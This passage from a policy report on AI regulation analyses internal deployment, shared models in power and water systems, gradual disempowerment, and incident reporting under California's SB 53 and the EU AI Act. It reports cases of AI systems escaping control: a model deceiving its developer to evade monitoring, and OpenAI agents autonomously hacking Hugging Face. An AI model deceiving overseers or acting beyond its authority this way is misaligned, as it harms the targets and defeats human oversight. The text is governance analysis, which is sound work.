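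The clause does not cover versions of a model that stay in isolation and do no real work, so developers would not have to write a report on every one of the many versions their researchers try out. It would slow down a company that wanted to put every new version to work the same day, but that company's assessments would also go out of date fastest.

### How each design performs

A rights-based law does nothing about an internal system until someone is harmed, and then it helps only people or companies that can show an injury. Hugging Face could complain about a break-in to its own servers. Before July, it had no more grounds for complaint than Ruth did, even though OpenAI's staff had known for weeks that the models were getting out.

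A duty of care like the one in section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies to how a developer runs its business, so it covers testing, internal use and release without having to define deployment. It would also bind a laboratory with no revenue. But an inspector can act only after learning that a dangerous system exists. And because section 3 protects only health and safety, it would not cover a company's use of a secret model to outmanoeuvre its regulators.

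Of the three designs, only a systemic-risk duty gives a regulator regular information about what is happening inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It adds that California still has to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. For now, the state laws let developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, so a regulator might receive an accurate summary of a dangerous practice and have no clear power to stop it.

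A legislature can cover more by combining a systemic-risk duty with a duty of care. The assessments required under the systemic-risk duty would show an inspector where to look, and the duty of care would let the inspector order changes, even for a use the drafters did not foresee. Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in the country's approach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

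## Covering AI that runs power, water, transport and finance

Power companies, waterworks and banks, unlike AI laboratories, have had inspectors for decades. Other laws already require most operators to keep their services safe, so an AI law has less to do here than it does for internal deployment. It still has to address software that those laws don't cover, and the danger that many operators will buy the same software and fail at the same time.

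### What AI does in infrastructure now

Most of the AI that operators have publicly described advises staff, who make the decisions. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, which uses generative AI to summarise outage reports for engineers. Britain's electricity system operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power when deciding how much backup generation to keep ready. Google's Green Light project analyses driving data to suggest new traffic-light timings in cities including Hamburg and Boston, where engineers decide whether to adopt them.

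Banks have long used older kinds of machine learning to block suspicious card payments automatically. They seem more careful with generative AI. QA Financial's *G20 finance body warns of deepening software risks* quotes international regulators as finding "apparently limited use for critical functions".

Software that only gives advice can still contribute to a disaster. In August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without warning. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine, and for more than an hour they did not realise how serious the faults on their lines were. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. The alarm software was not AI and did not control any part of the grid.

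### Rights that arrive after the failure

Nobody could have sued FirstEnergy before the blackout. It created millions of possible claimants, but most had little reason to sue.

Even people with obvious losses may have no legal claim. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a lawsuit by stranded passengers because a law deregulating the airlines barred their claims, but a Georgia judge let most of Delta Air Lines' case against CrowdStrike go ahead.

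A legislature can make rights more useful after a failure by setting the compensation in advance. British households can claim a fixed payment after a long power cut without proving whose fault it was. Fixed payments deal with the threshold problem and the difficulty of proof, but they do little to prevent a rare disaster, since an operator may never have to pay.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

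Point 2 of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems are listed because their failure could endanger life and health "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary social and economic life, according to *Recital 55*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A regulator can therefore act without identifying anyone in danger.

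Point 2 does not mention finance, railways, aviation or shipping. Trains, aircraft and ships' equipment have their own safety laws, and most of the Act's requirements do not apply to them directly. In finance, the high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, which are decisions about individuals. A bank's use of AI to manage its cash reserves would not be covered.

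The Commission's draft guidelines, issued in May 2026, interpret "safety component" narrowly. They are not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects authorities to use them as a benchmark. In the draft's examples, given in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow is not. By that reasoning, Green Light in Hamburg would probably fall outside the rules, as would a European version of Genie or of the British solar forecasts.

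Some of the examples are hard to defend. One system forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and interrupt the supply, but says the system is not high-risk because there is no "direct link" to the potential harm. It also excludes a system that warns of coming outages, because a false warning would not cause one. That is true, but the 2003 blackout involved alarms that never sounded. The Commission treats a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk in one example, but not a very similar system in another, where a human operator checks the findings.

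The July 2026 amendment may force the Commission to reconsider. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or optimising performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The grid forecast arguably meets that test. The test also limits a loophole. According to a recital, the provider determines whether its system has a safety purpose, so a company could call its product an "optimisation tool", but the product would still be included if its failure would endanger health and safety.

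Developers of high-risk infrastructure systems have to manage risks and make human oversight possible, but they check their own compliance. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, Article 43 does not involve an outside assessor for these systems, although the Commission can add one later.

The Act's definition of a serious incident has a more basic flaw. It covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", but engineers eventually restore power after almost every blackout. A blackout that killed someone or seriously damaged property would count on those grounds, but a day-long blackout that did neither might not. Deleting "and irreversible" would fix this.

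### The postponed dates

The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for systems on the Annex III list by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. The European Union said it did this because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

The exemption for older systems could last much longer than the delay. It applies to a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that sells one AI pressure controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the requirements. This matters more for waterworks equipment, which may stay in use for decades, than for recruitment software. The 2030 deadline for public authorities may cover a city-run waterworks, but a private one might never have to comply.

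### Two exceptions for infrastructure

Two of the Act's provisions that focus on individuals, the right to an explanation (Article 86) and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27), exclude the systems in point 2. The Article 27 duty also binds private companies that provide public services.

For most failures, the exceptions make sense. If a pressure sensor fails and a street floods, there is no decision about the residents to explain to them. An engineer's report on the sensor would be more useful than an assessment of its effect on their rights. A detailed public explanation might also help someone planning an attack. A resident who suspects a breach of the Act can still file a complaint under Article 85.

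The exceptions are harder to justify when software decides who loses a service. Suppose a heatwave leaves a city short of electricity and an AI system chooses which districts to disconnect for two hours. It picks those where a cut costs businesses least, which usually means the same poor districts. A man in one of them who uses a ventilator at home loses power three times in a week. The system has worked as designed and prevented a wider blackout, so a safety inspector may see nothing wrong.

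Infrastructure companies can violate rights in this way without AI. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground, where customers could not easily read them, in a mostly Roma district. The court held that this could be discrimination, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could also rely on the ban on discrimination. She could see the meters, whereas the man with the ventilator would need to know how the software chose his district, and Article 86 does not entitle him to an explanation.

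A drafter can keep both exceptions for ordinary safety equipment and remove them for systems that decide who loses a service or who gets it back first. The operator would then have to assess the effects on groups such as home patients before using such a system.

### What the safety laws require

The case for leaving the rest to safety law depends on what that law requires. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, water, banking and several other sectors. They must manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and their senior managers must approve the measures. After a significant incident they have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. NIS2 covers accidental faults as well as attacks.

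The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with other threats to essential services, such as floods and sabotage. EU countries had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical operators. Each operator must assess its risks within nine months of being notified, and at least every four years after that.

American power companies must follow reliability standards written by NERC, an industry body, and approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In 2005, after the 2003 blackout, Congress gave the commission power to make such standards binding. One standard requires grid operators to check at least every 30 minutes whether the system could cope if an important line or power station failed. An operator whose AI stops working must still do the check. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, and the regulator does not have to show that anyone lost power.

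| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Who looks at several operators together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III point 2 | The developer | Manage the system's risks and allow human oversight | Nobody has a specific duty to |
| NIS2 | The operator | Manage digital risks and report incidents | EU countries may jointly assess a critical supply chain |
| Resilience directive | Operators identified as critical | Assess threats and prepare for disruption | Governments assess how sectors depend on one another |
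| US reliability standards | Grid operators and power companies | Keep the grid stable if an important part fails | Regional coordinators, mainly for the physical grid |

These laws are a good reason not to write a second set of safety rules for AI in a single power station, but they are much weaker where several operators depend on the same software.

### Ten operators and one shared model

Suppose ten electricity networks each have a 1 percent chance every year that their control software fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If all ten networks use the same model and the risk comes from a fault in that model, the chance that they all fail together is 1 percent.

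| | Independent software | One shared model with a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular network fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one network fails | About 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 1% |

Each network's own risk assessment gives the same figure, 1 percent, whether or not the ten networks share a supplier. An inspector who read all ten reports would have no reason to worry unless the reports also named the supplier. Yet if all ten networks failed together, none could borrow power from its neighbours, as a single failed network can.

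Real operators are never as independent as the first column assumes, because they share the weather and much of their ordinary software. Even buying from different suppliers may help less than expected. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran a million tests on each version and found that several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have by chance. AI models trained on similar data could plausibly share weaknesses in the same way.

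Even a small shared risk changes the result. If only a tenth of each network's risk comes from a common fault, the chance that all ten fail is still about 1 in 1,000.

A supplier may be right that its shared model is better than the ten programs it replaced, but the model can still raise the country's expected loss. Suppose it cuts each network's annual risk of failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. One network failing alone costs 10 million euros, because its neighbours help, while all ten failing together costs 10 billion. With independent software, the expected loss is about 1 million euros a year (ten networks, each with a 1 percent chance of losing 10 million). With the shared model, it is ten times as high, at 10 million euros a year (a 0.1 percent chance that all ten fail together and lose 10 billion).

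A regulator therefore can't leave this choice to the operators, even if they are careful and honest. But the AI Act makes the problem hard to detect. Developers register infrastructure systems nationally, not in the EU database that covers most other high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment also leaves infrastructure systems to national authorities instead of the AI Office. If the ten networks were in ten countries, ten authorities might each approve the same model without knowing that the others had approved it.

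Article 82 could help once somebody notices a danger. It lets a national authority order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or another public interest. An authority could argue that a model's dominance of the market creates such a danger, although the article seems to have been written for faults in a single system.

### What financial supervisors have learned

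Financial supervisors have studied shared dependence on AI more closely than regulators of power and water have. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, reported that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. Banks are vulnerable if they have few alternatives to these suppliers. The board also listed market correlations as a danger, because firms that use similar models may buy and sell at the same time.

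The board admitted that authorities know little about how far this has gone. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes it as calling these vulnerabilities "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are limited. The board was warning about what could happen and did not describe an actual crisis caused by a shared AI model. But supervisors who can't see which firms use which models would struggle to notice a dangerous concentration.

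By 2026 the most urgent worry was hacking. An advanced model that finds a weakness in widely used software could help someone attack every firm that runs it. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, called for resilience among "critical third-party technology providers and other common service providers" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports the board's concern that rushed or badly executed patches may themselves cause disruption, as the CrowdStrike update did.

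The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors combine these registers to identify suppliers that many firms rely on and could not easily replace. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they can now oversee all 19 directly. Power and water regulators have no equally direct system.

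### Choosing a design for infrastructure

Individual rights are of limited use here. Fixed compensation helps people after a failure, and a right to an explanation would help the man with the ventilator, but neither lets anyone challenge ten networks' dependence on one model before the model fails.

A duty of care works well for a single operator. Under section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act, an inspector could order a waterworks to install a mechanical limit on chlorine, whatever its AI recommends. The duty works badly for shared software because reasonable care is usually judged one business at a time, so a network that switched to the better shared model could show it had cut its own risk by nine-tenths.

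A systemic-risk duty suits this problem best, provided that it covers suppliers of specialised software as well as the largest general-purpose models. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules would not cover a modest forecasting model, even if every network in Europe used it. The supplier usually has the best information, since it knows who its customers are. A clause might read:

> Anyone who supplies an AI system for operating an essential service must give the regulator an up-to-date list of the operators that rely on it, and must introduce changes in stages, so that a fault cannot reach all of them at once.

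Operators would also have to name the model behind each system they use, because a company that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has built it into a grid controller. The regulator should keep the combined list secret, since an attacker could use it to find where one break-in would do the most damage. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the rule on stages, because a slow repair leaves some operators exposed to a known weakness.

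With that list, a regulator could test all the operators together, much as bank supervisors test whether several banks could survive the same crash. It might ask ten network operators to assume that their shared model is unavailable for a day in January. Any that could not cope would have to keep a second system or enough trained staff to run the network by hand. The staff would need regular practice, because engineers who always follow the software's advice may forget how to manage without it.

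## Covering a gradual loss of human control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a whole society could lose control of its affairs, much as a power company's engineers can forget how to run the grid by hand. The company can hire retired engineers to teach them, but the paper argues that a society could be unable to recover control. In their scenario, institutions gradually stop needing people and then have less reason to serve them, without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning a takeover.

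### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate action, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, but mostly because these institutions can't work without people. A government that treats its taxpayers, clerks and soldiers badly enough will run short of money or face a mutiny, whatever rights those people have on paper. People easily overlook this protection because every society so far has had it.

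In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies therefore mostly employ people to make things that other people want. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and buy less, and more of the economy might serve the needs of AI systems.

Culture has a similar safeguard. A movement that ruins its followers tends to die out, because healthier communities outcompete it. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a destructive idea could survive without healthy followers.

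In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-rich countries, whose governments need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and automated its police would depend on citizens even less. It would also employ fewer officials who could refuse an order.

When a healthy institution corrects a failing one, the correction can move the weakness elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every household 2,000 euros a month. The households can pay their bills, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their new wealth lobbying the government and influencing voters.

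Competition keeps the process going even if people dislike it, because it gives everyone involved a sensible reason to hand more decisions to AI. A bank whose staff check every loan may lose customers to one that decides in seconds, and a country that insists on human military decisions may fear a neighbour that doesn't.

People might end up richer than they are now, with almost no say in how society works. In the worst case, AI systems would outcompete them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, a condition that is useful for drafting regulation. By that test, a benefits office that relies on software but could decide claims itself within a month has not lost control.

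### Nothing to report and nobody to blame

Suppose a city employs 20 people to decide benefit claims and replaces two of them with software every year. Waiting times fall from eight weeks to two days, claimants are pleased, and the council approves each budget in a public vote. After eight years four caseworkers remain, and they approve whatever the software recommends. The council has broken no law, and nobody can name the day the city lost control. This is why the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is hard to turn into law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains that a gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

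California's SB 53 limits its definition of catastrophic risk to deaths and losses from a single incident, so the city's eight budgets would not qualify even if someone could put a price on the damage. The duty to report has the same gap. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer. In the benefits office, the caseworkers stopped reading the files, but nobody was hurt or deceived.

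The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of each high-risk system, which will include software that decides on public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for a tendency to trust it too much, and override it. This is a good rule for one system, but suppose that four systems handle each family's claim: one checks documents, one estimates income, one scores fraud risk and one drafts the decision. Each has a trained overseer, who assumes that the other three are right. All four systems could comply with the Act without anyone considering whether the family should get the money.

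*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a similar problem: when AI agents from different organisations work together, their interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can prevent. Developers' own safety policies tend to focus on individual models. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Google DeepMind considers whether its models could undermine human control, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception. An honest model could pass such tests and still replace the caseworkers.

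### Sweden's advice to use existing law better

Heidi Lund's *Collective Societal Risks* (Swedish National Board of Trade, 2026) examines a related gap in EU law. It focuses on lawful AI products that each influence people slightly. For example, a shopping site may learn that a customer responds to urgent offers and show her more and more of them, with "buy now, pay later" credit. One recommendation does no harm, but millions of similar ones may change how a population spends its money.

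Lund argues that EU regulators are poorly equipped to deal with a gradual loss of human control because they look for a defective product, illegal content or an injured individual. Lund adds that market surveillance authorities handle products and other regulators handle platforms, but societal risks have "no single regulatory owner".

Lund cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections as evidence that small influences add up. Researchers estimated that a reminder to vote, which for most users included pictures of friends who had voted, produced about 340,000 extra votes. That is less than 1 percent of the people in the experiment, yet it could decide a close election. But the experiment lasted one day and encouraged something most people approve of, so it is weak evidence of a lasting loss of control. Lund acknowledges that researchers still disagree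 about the size of effects such as filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with.

Without proposing new legislation, Lund recommends treating recommendation systems and addictive design as central risks under the Digital Services Act, enforcing the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently, and giving regulators better access to data. The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, over addictive design and "rabbit holes", suggest that existing law can do much of this for large platforms.

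It can do much less about the benefits office, which is not a platform and does not manipulate anyone. Lund discusses influence on consumers and other users, not governments that delegate their own decisions. Even Lund's comparison with chemicals suggests that new law may be necessary. European rules once dealt with hazardous substances separately, which did not work well for repeated exposure to many of them, so the EU introduced a new regulation, REACH.

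### Whether the forecast is right

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could use AI to invest it, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. On this view, a small group of people would probably end up with most of the power. According to the critique, if developers learn to make AI do what people intend, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

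Kulveit replied in the comments that formal ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II. This is a good objection to the analogy because it suggests that powerful people rarely give up control without a fight. It is less reassuring about ordinary caseworkers and voters, who have much less power to resist.

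This disagreement matters less to a legislator than to a forecaster. Citizens who lose their influence over the benefits office are in much the same position whether that influence passes to AI systems or to the few people who own them. Someone monitoring the office would also notice many of the same changes in either case.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that slows it down. People organise against technologies they fear, and even the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict. This is a strong reason to doubt that society would slide smoothly towards disempowerment. But people can't resist what they don't notice, and the city's claimants had noticed only that their money came sooner.

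The critique also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. A sensible compromise is to start measuring human control now and delay most restrictions until the measurements show a problem. If the forecast is wrong, the government will have spent little more than the cost of collecting the data.

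### Choice, voting and state overreach

Claimants who get an answer in two days may not want the old system back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that not handing control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since human decision-makers can be selfish and incompetent. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, one of the original paper's co-authors replies that a powerful company or government will probably have built the AI, so the AI may not serve the people it affects.

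A legislature should be slow to overrule people's preferences, but it should also find out what they are. The city's voters saw eight small changes, and nobody asked them about the combined effect. A vote on the combined effect would respect their preferences better than banning the software or letting the process continue unexamined.

Voters can already remove a council they dislike, but this protects them only if the new council can do something different. If 16 caseworkers have left and only the software company understands how the office works, restoring human decisions could take years. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. Voting rights therefore need support from rules that keep alternatives available.

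State overreach is a more serious problem for a drafter. A ministry with the power to prevent "loss of human influence over culture" could use it against almost any song, newspaper or religion. Lund compares the EU, the United States and China and finds that China can do the most about lawful but harmful influence, using methods incompatible with democratic values. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that controls culture gains great power over how its citizens understand the world.

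A safer law would limit how public authorities delegate their own decisions and leave people free to read, watch and say what they like. It would do little about the cultural part of the forecast, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff.

### Choosing the tools

Each possible tool needs something to measure and someone with a duty to act on the result.

| Tool | What to measure | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
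| Published indicators | How many files staff examine, how many errors they catch, and how quickly they could work without the software | Each authority reports, and auditors check |
| Monitoring agency | Trends across all authorities | The agency warns, and the government replies to parliament |
| Cap on delegation | Which decisions AI makes or largely determines | The authority keeps within the limit, and courts enforce it |
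| Review clause | Total change since a fixed starting year | An elected body votes on whether to continue |
| Competition law | Suppliers' market shares and the cost of switching | The competition authority |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several national indicators, including labour's share of GDP, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and the complexity of legislation. These are easy to misread. Labour's share could fall because human shareholders are getting richer, and many laws were hard to understand long before AI. Measurements inside a particular institution are more informative.

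An auditor can test whether officials are still checking the software by planting errors. The rate at which they overrule it does not show this, because that rate also falls when the software improves. Suppose the auditor puts 200 wrong recommendations among the city's files each year and removes them before they affect anyone. If the caseworkers catch 160 in the first year and 40 in the fourth, they have largely stopped checking. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* cautions that tests of human oversight tend to find the failures their designers expect. They can miss caseworkers who spot mistakes but do nothing about them for fear of liability, so the auditor should also record what happens after someone notices an error.

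Another test could show whether the software is changing the office's values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of people and AI, whose work may express different values. The city could give the same 100 hardship claims to caseworkers who use the software and to others who don't. If the first group rejected many more claims, the council could consider whether it had wanted a stricter policy.

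Governments should be wary of combining such results into one score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence, but acknowledges that the scale does not show how influence is distributed. A country where everyone scores 0.5 has the same average as one where half the people score 1 and the rest score 0.

A monitoring agency like the one Smuha proposes could spot a trend that looks minor in any one office. It could not order anyone to change course, so the law should require the government to respond to its findings. Under Britain's climate legislation, for example, an independent committee reports on progress every year, and the government must respond in Parliament.

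In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to administrative law for caps and review clauses. Administrative law deals with expert agencies that may drift from the goals their legislature set. Its rules cover when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate and which procedures keep the agency to those goals. A legislature could set similar rules for officials who delegate to AI.

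A numerical cap, such as a ban on automating more than half of all decisions, would be easy to evade. If a caseworker clicks "approve" on 400 automated recommendations a day, none of those decisions officially counts as automated. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of risk-based regulation, because organisations learn to satisfy the formal categories while the harm continues or moves elsewhere. A more practical rule would reserve a short list of serious decisions, such as taking a child into care, for human officials and require them to record their own reasons.

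Review clauses need a fixed starting point. Suppose the number of files that staff properly examine falls by 5 percent every year. A rule requiring a review after a fall of more than 10 percent in one year would never apply, yet after 14 years the staff would examine fewer than half as many files as at the start. A better clause might read:

> A public authority may use an AI system to make or recommend decisions about individuals for up to four years at a time. Before each renewal, the authority must publish how many decisions its staff properly examine, and how many they properly examined in the year before it first used AI. It must also show that its staff could take over the work within 60 days. The elected body responsible for the authority must then vote on the renewal.

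The 60-day test matters because a vote means little if the authority can no longer manage without the software. Passing it would cost money, since the city might have to keep ten trained caseworkers instead of four. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mainly as stopgaps, because costly limits give people a reason to get around them and countries without them may pull ahead. But a benefits office has no foreign rivals, so limits there could probably last longer than in banking or defence.

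From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The review does not include the most relevant definition, "catastrophic risk", so the department has no duty to consider whether the single-incident rule excludes slower harms. The legislature could fix this by adding "catastrophic risk" to the definitions under review.

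A legislature should consider hard-to-reverse steps before it allows them. For example, some scholars propose letting AI agents make contracts and hold other private-law rights, partly to encourage useful trade. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that full legal status might enable AI agents to develop rules hostile to human interests. Such rights are much easier to withhold than to take back once a large part of the economy relies on them.

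Competition law can prevent one company from controlling the software in every benefits office. An authority could block a merger or, if a dominant supplier abused its position, make it easier for customers to switch. But software from twenty rival suppliers could replace caseworkers as thoroughly as software from one, and stronger competition might speed this up. If banks agreed among themselves to keep human loan officers, a competition authority might treat the agreement as a cartel. A legislature that wants people to keep making certain decisions in private business therefore has to impose the same requirement on every competitor.

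## Detecting breaches and enforcing the law when no one complains

Rules that protect everyone achieve little if nobody notices when a company or public office breaks them. Elena, the bank customer in Vienna, knew she had lost a loan and had a reason to complain. Without someone like her, enforcement requires another way to detect breaches and an authority willing and able to act on them.

### What companies tell investors

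Companies might reveal these harms themselves if harming the public eventually costs them money. American securities law makes this testable, because companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared what companies told investors with what went wrong. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they had company filings from both before and after the event. They counted an incident as missed if the company mentioned that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

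Companies missed half of the incidents. They missed 41 percent of those that harmed individuals or organisations, 53 percent of those that harmed groups, and 78 percent of those that harmed society as a whole. They also missed 98 percent (165 of 169) of the incidents involving "social system harms", meaning damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or afterwards.

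Chance does not explain the gap. Companies disclosed 1 percent of social system harms in advance, compared with 29 percent when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. The gap has not closed as companies have learned more about AI. They missed 85 percent of incidents involving discriminatory or toxic portrayals of social groups before 2024 and 3 percent since, but the share for social system harms fell only from 99 to 96 percent.

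Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits. The databases depend on press coverage, and the sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A filing counts as a match if it mentions the right type of risk, even vaguely. The AI models may have misread some passages. The researchers also could not see whether an undisclosed incident had cost the company anything, so they do not treat missing disclosures as breaches of the law. For harms with no identifiable victim, the dependence on press coverage probably makes the results too optimistic, since the data leave out any harm that no journalist noticed.

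Publicity can still make companies safer. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But the law required those records whether or not investors cared about them. A legislature that wants to know about harm to society has to require companies to report that harm specifically.

### Reporting incidents to the state

California's SB 53 asks developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

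- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

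Only deception can count as an incident before anyone has suffered harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

This matters most for theft. Suppose a criminal copies the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon. The developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it results in injury or death, even though the police would have the best chance of preventing an attack in the first few days after the theft. Aviation authorities, by contrast, collect reports of near misses to learn about dangers before a plane crashes.

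The narrower list of reportable events would be easier to apply, because a death is easy to establish, while a developer and a regulator could argue for months about whether an event was a near miss. A longer list might also overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, but the state could solve that by requiring immediate reports of serious events and a monthly list of the rest.

The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their basic approach. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a developer cannot gain time by investigating slowly. Shorter deadlines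 lead to earlier reports, but only of events that meet the legal definition of an incident.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more widely, to include a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. All of these still require something bad to have happened. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and calls for developers of the most advanced models to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

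The public learns little from either system. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that serious incident reports under the AI Act go to the authorities, not the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law because the details might endanger people. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary that doesn't name the companies. An outsider who hears about an accident therefore cannot check whether the developer reported it.

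Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Ruth, the teacher who read a leaked memo about a skipped safety test, could not report it this way, because a skipped test is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

### OpenAI's incidents under these definitions

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that 700 of OpenAI's agents took part without any human directing them. Yet the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB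 1047, and sign this narrower one instead. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

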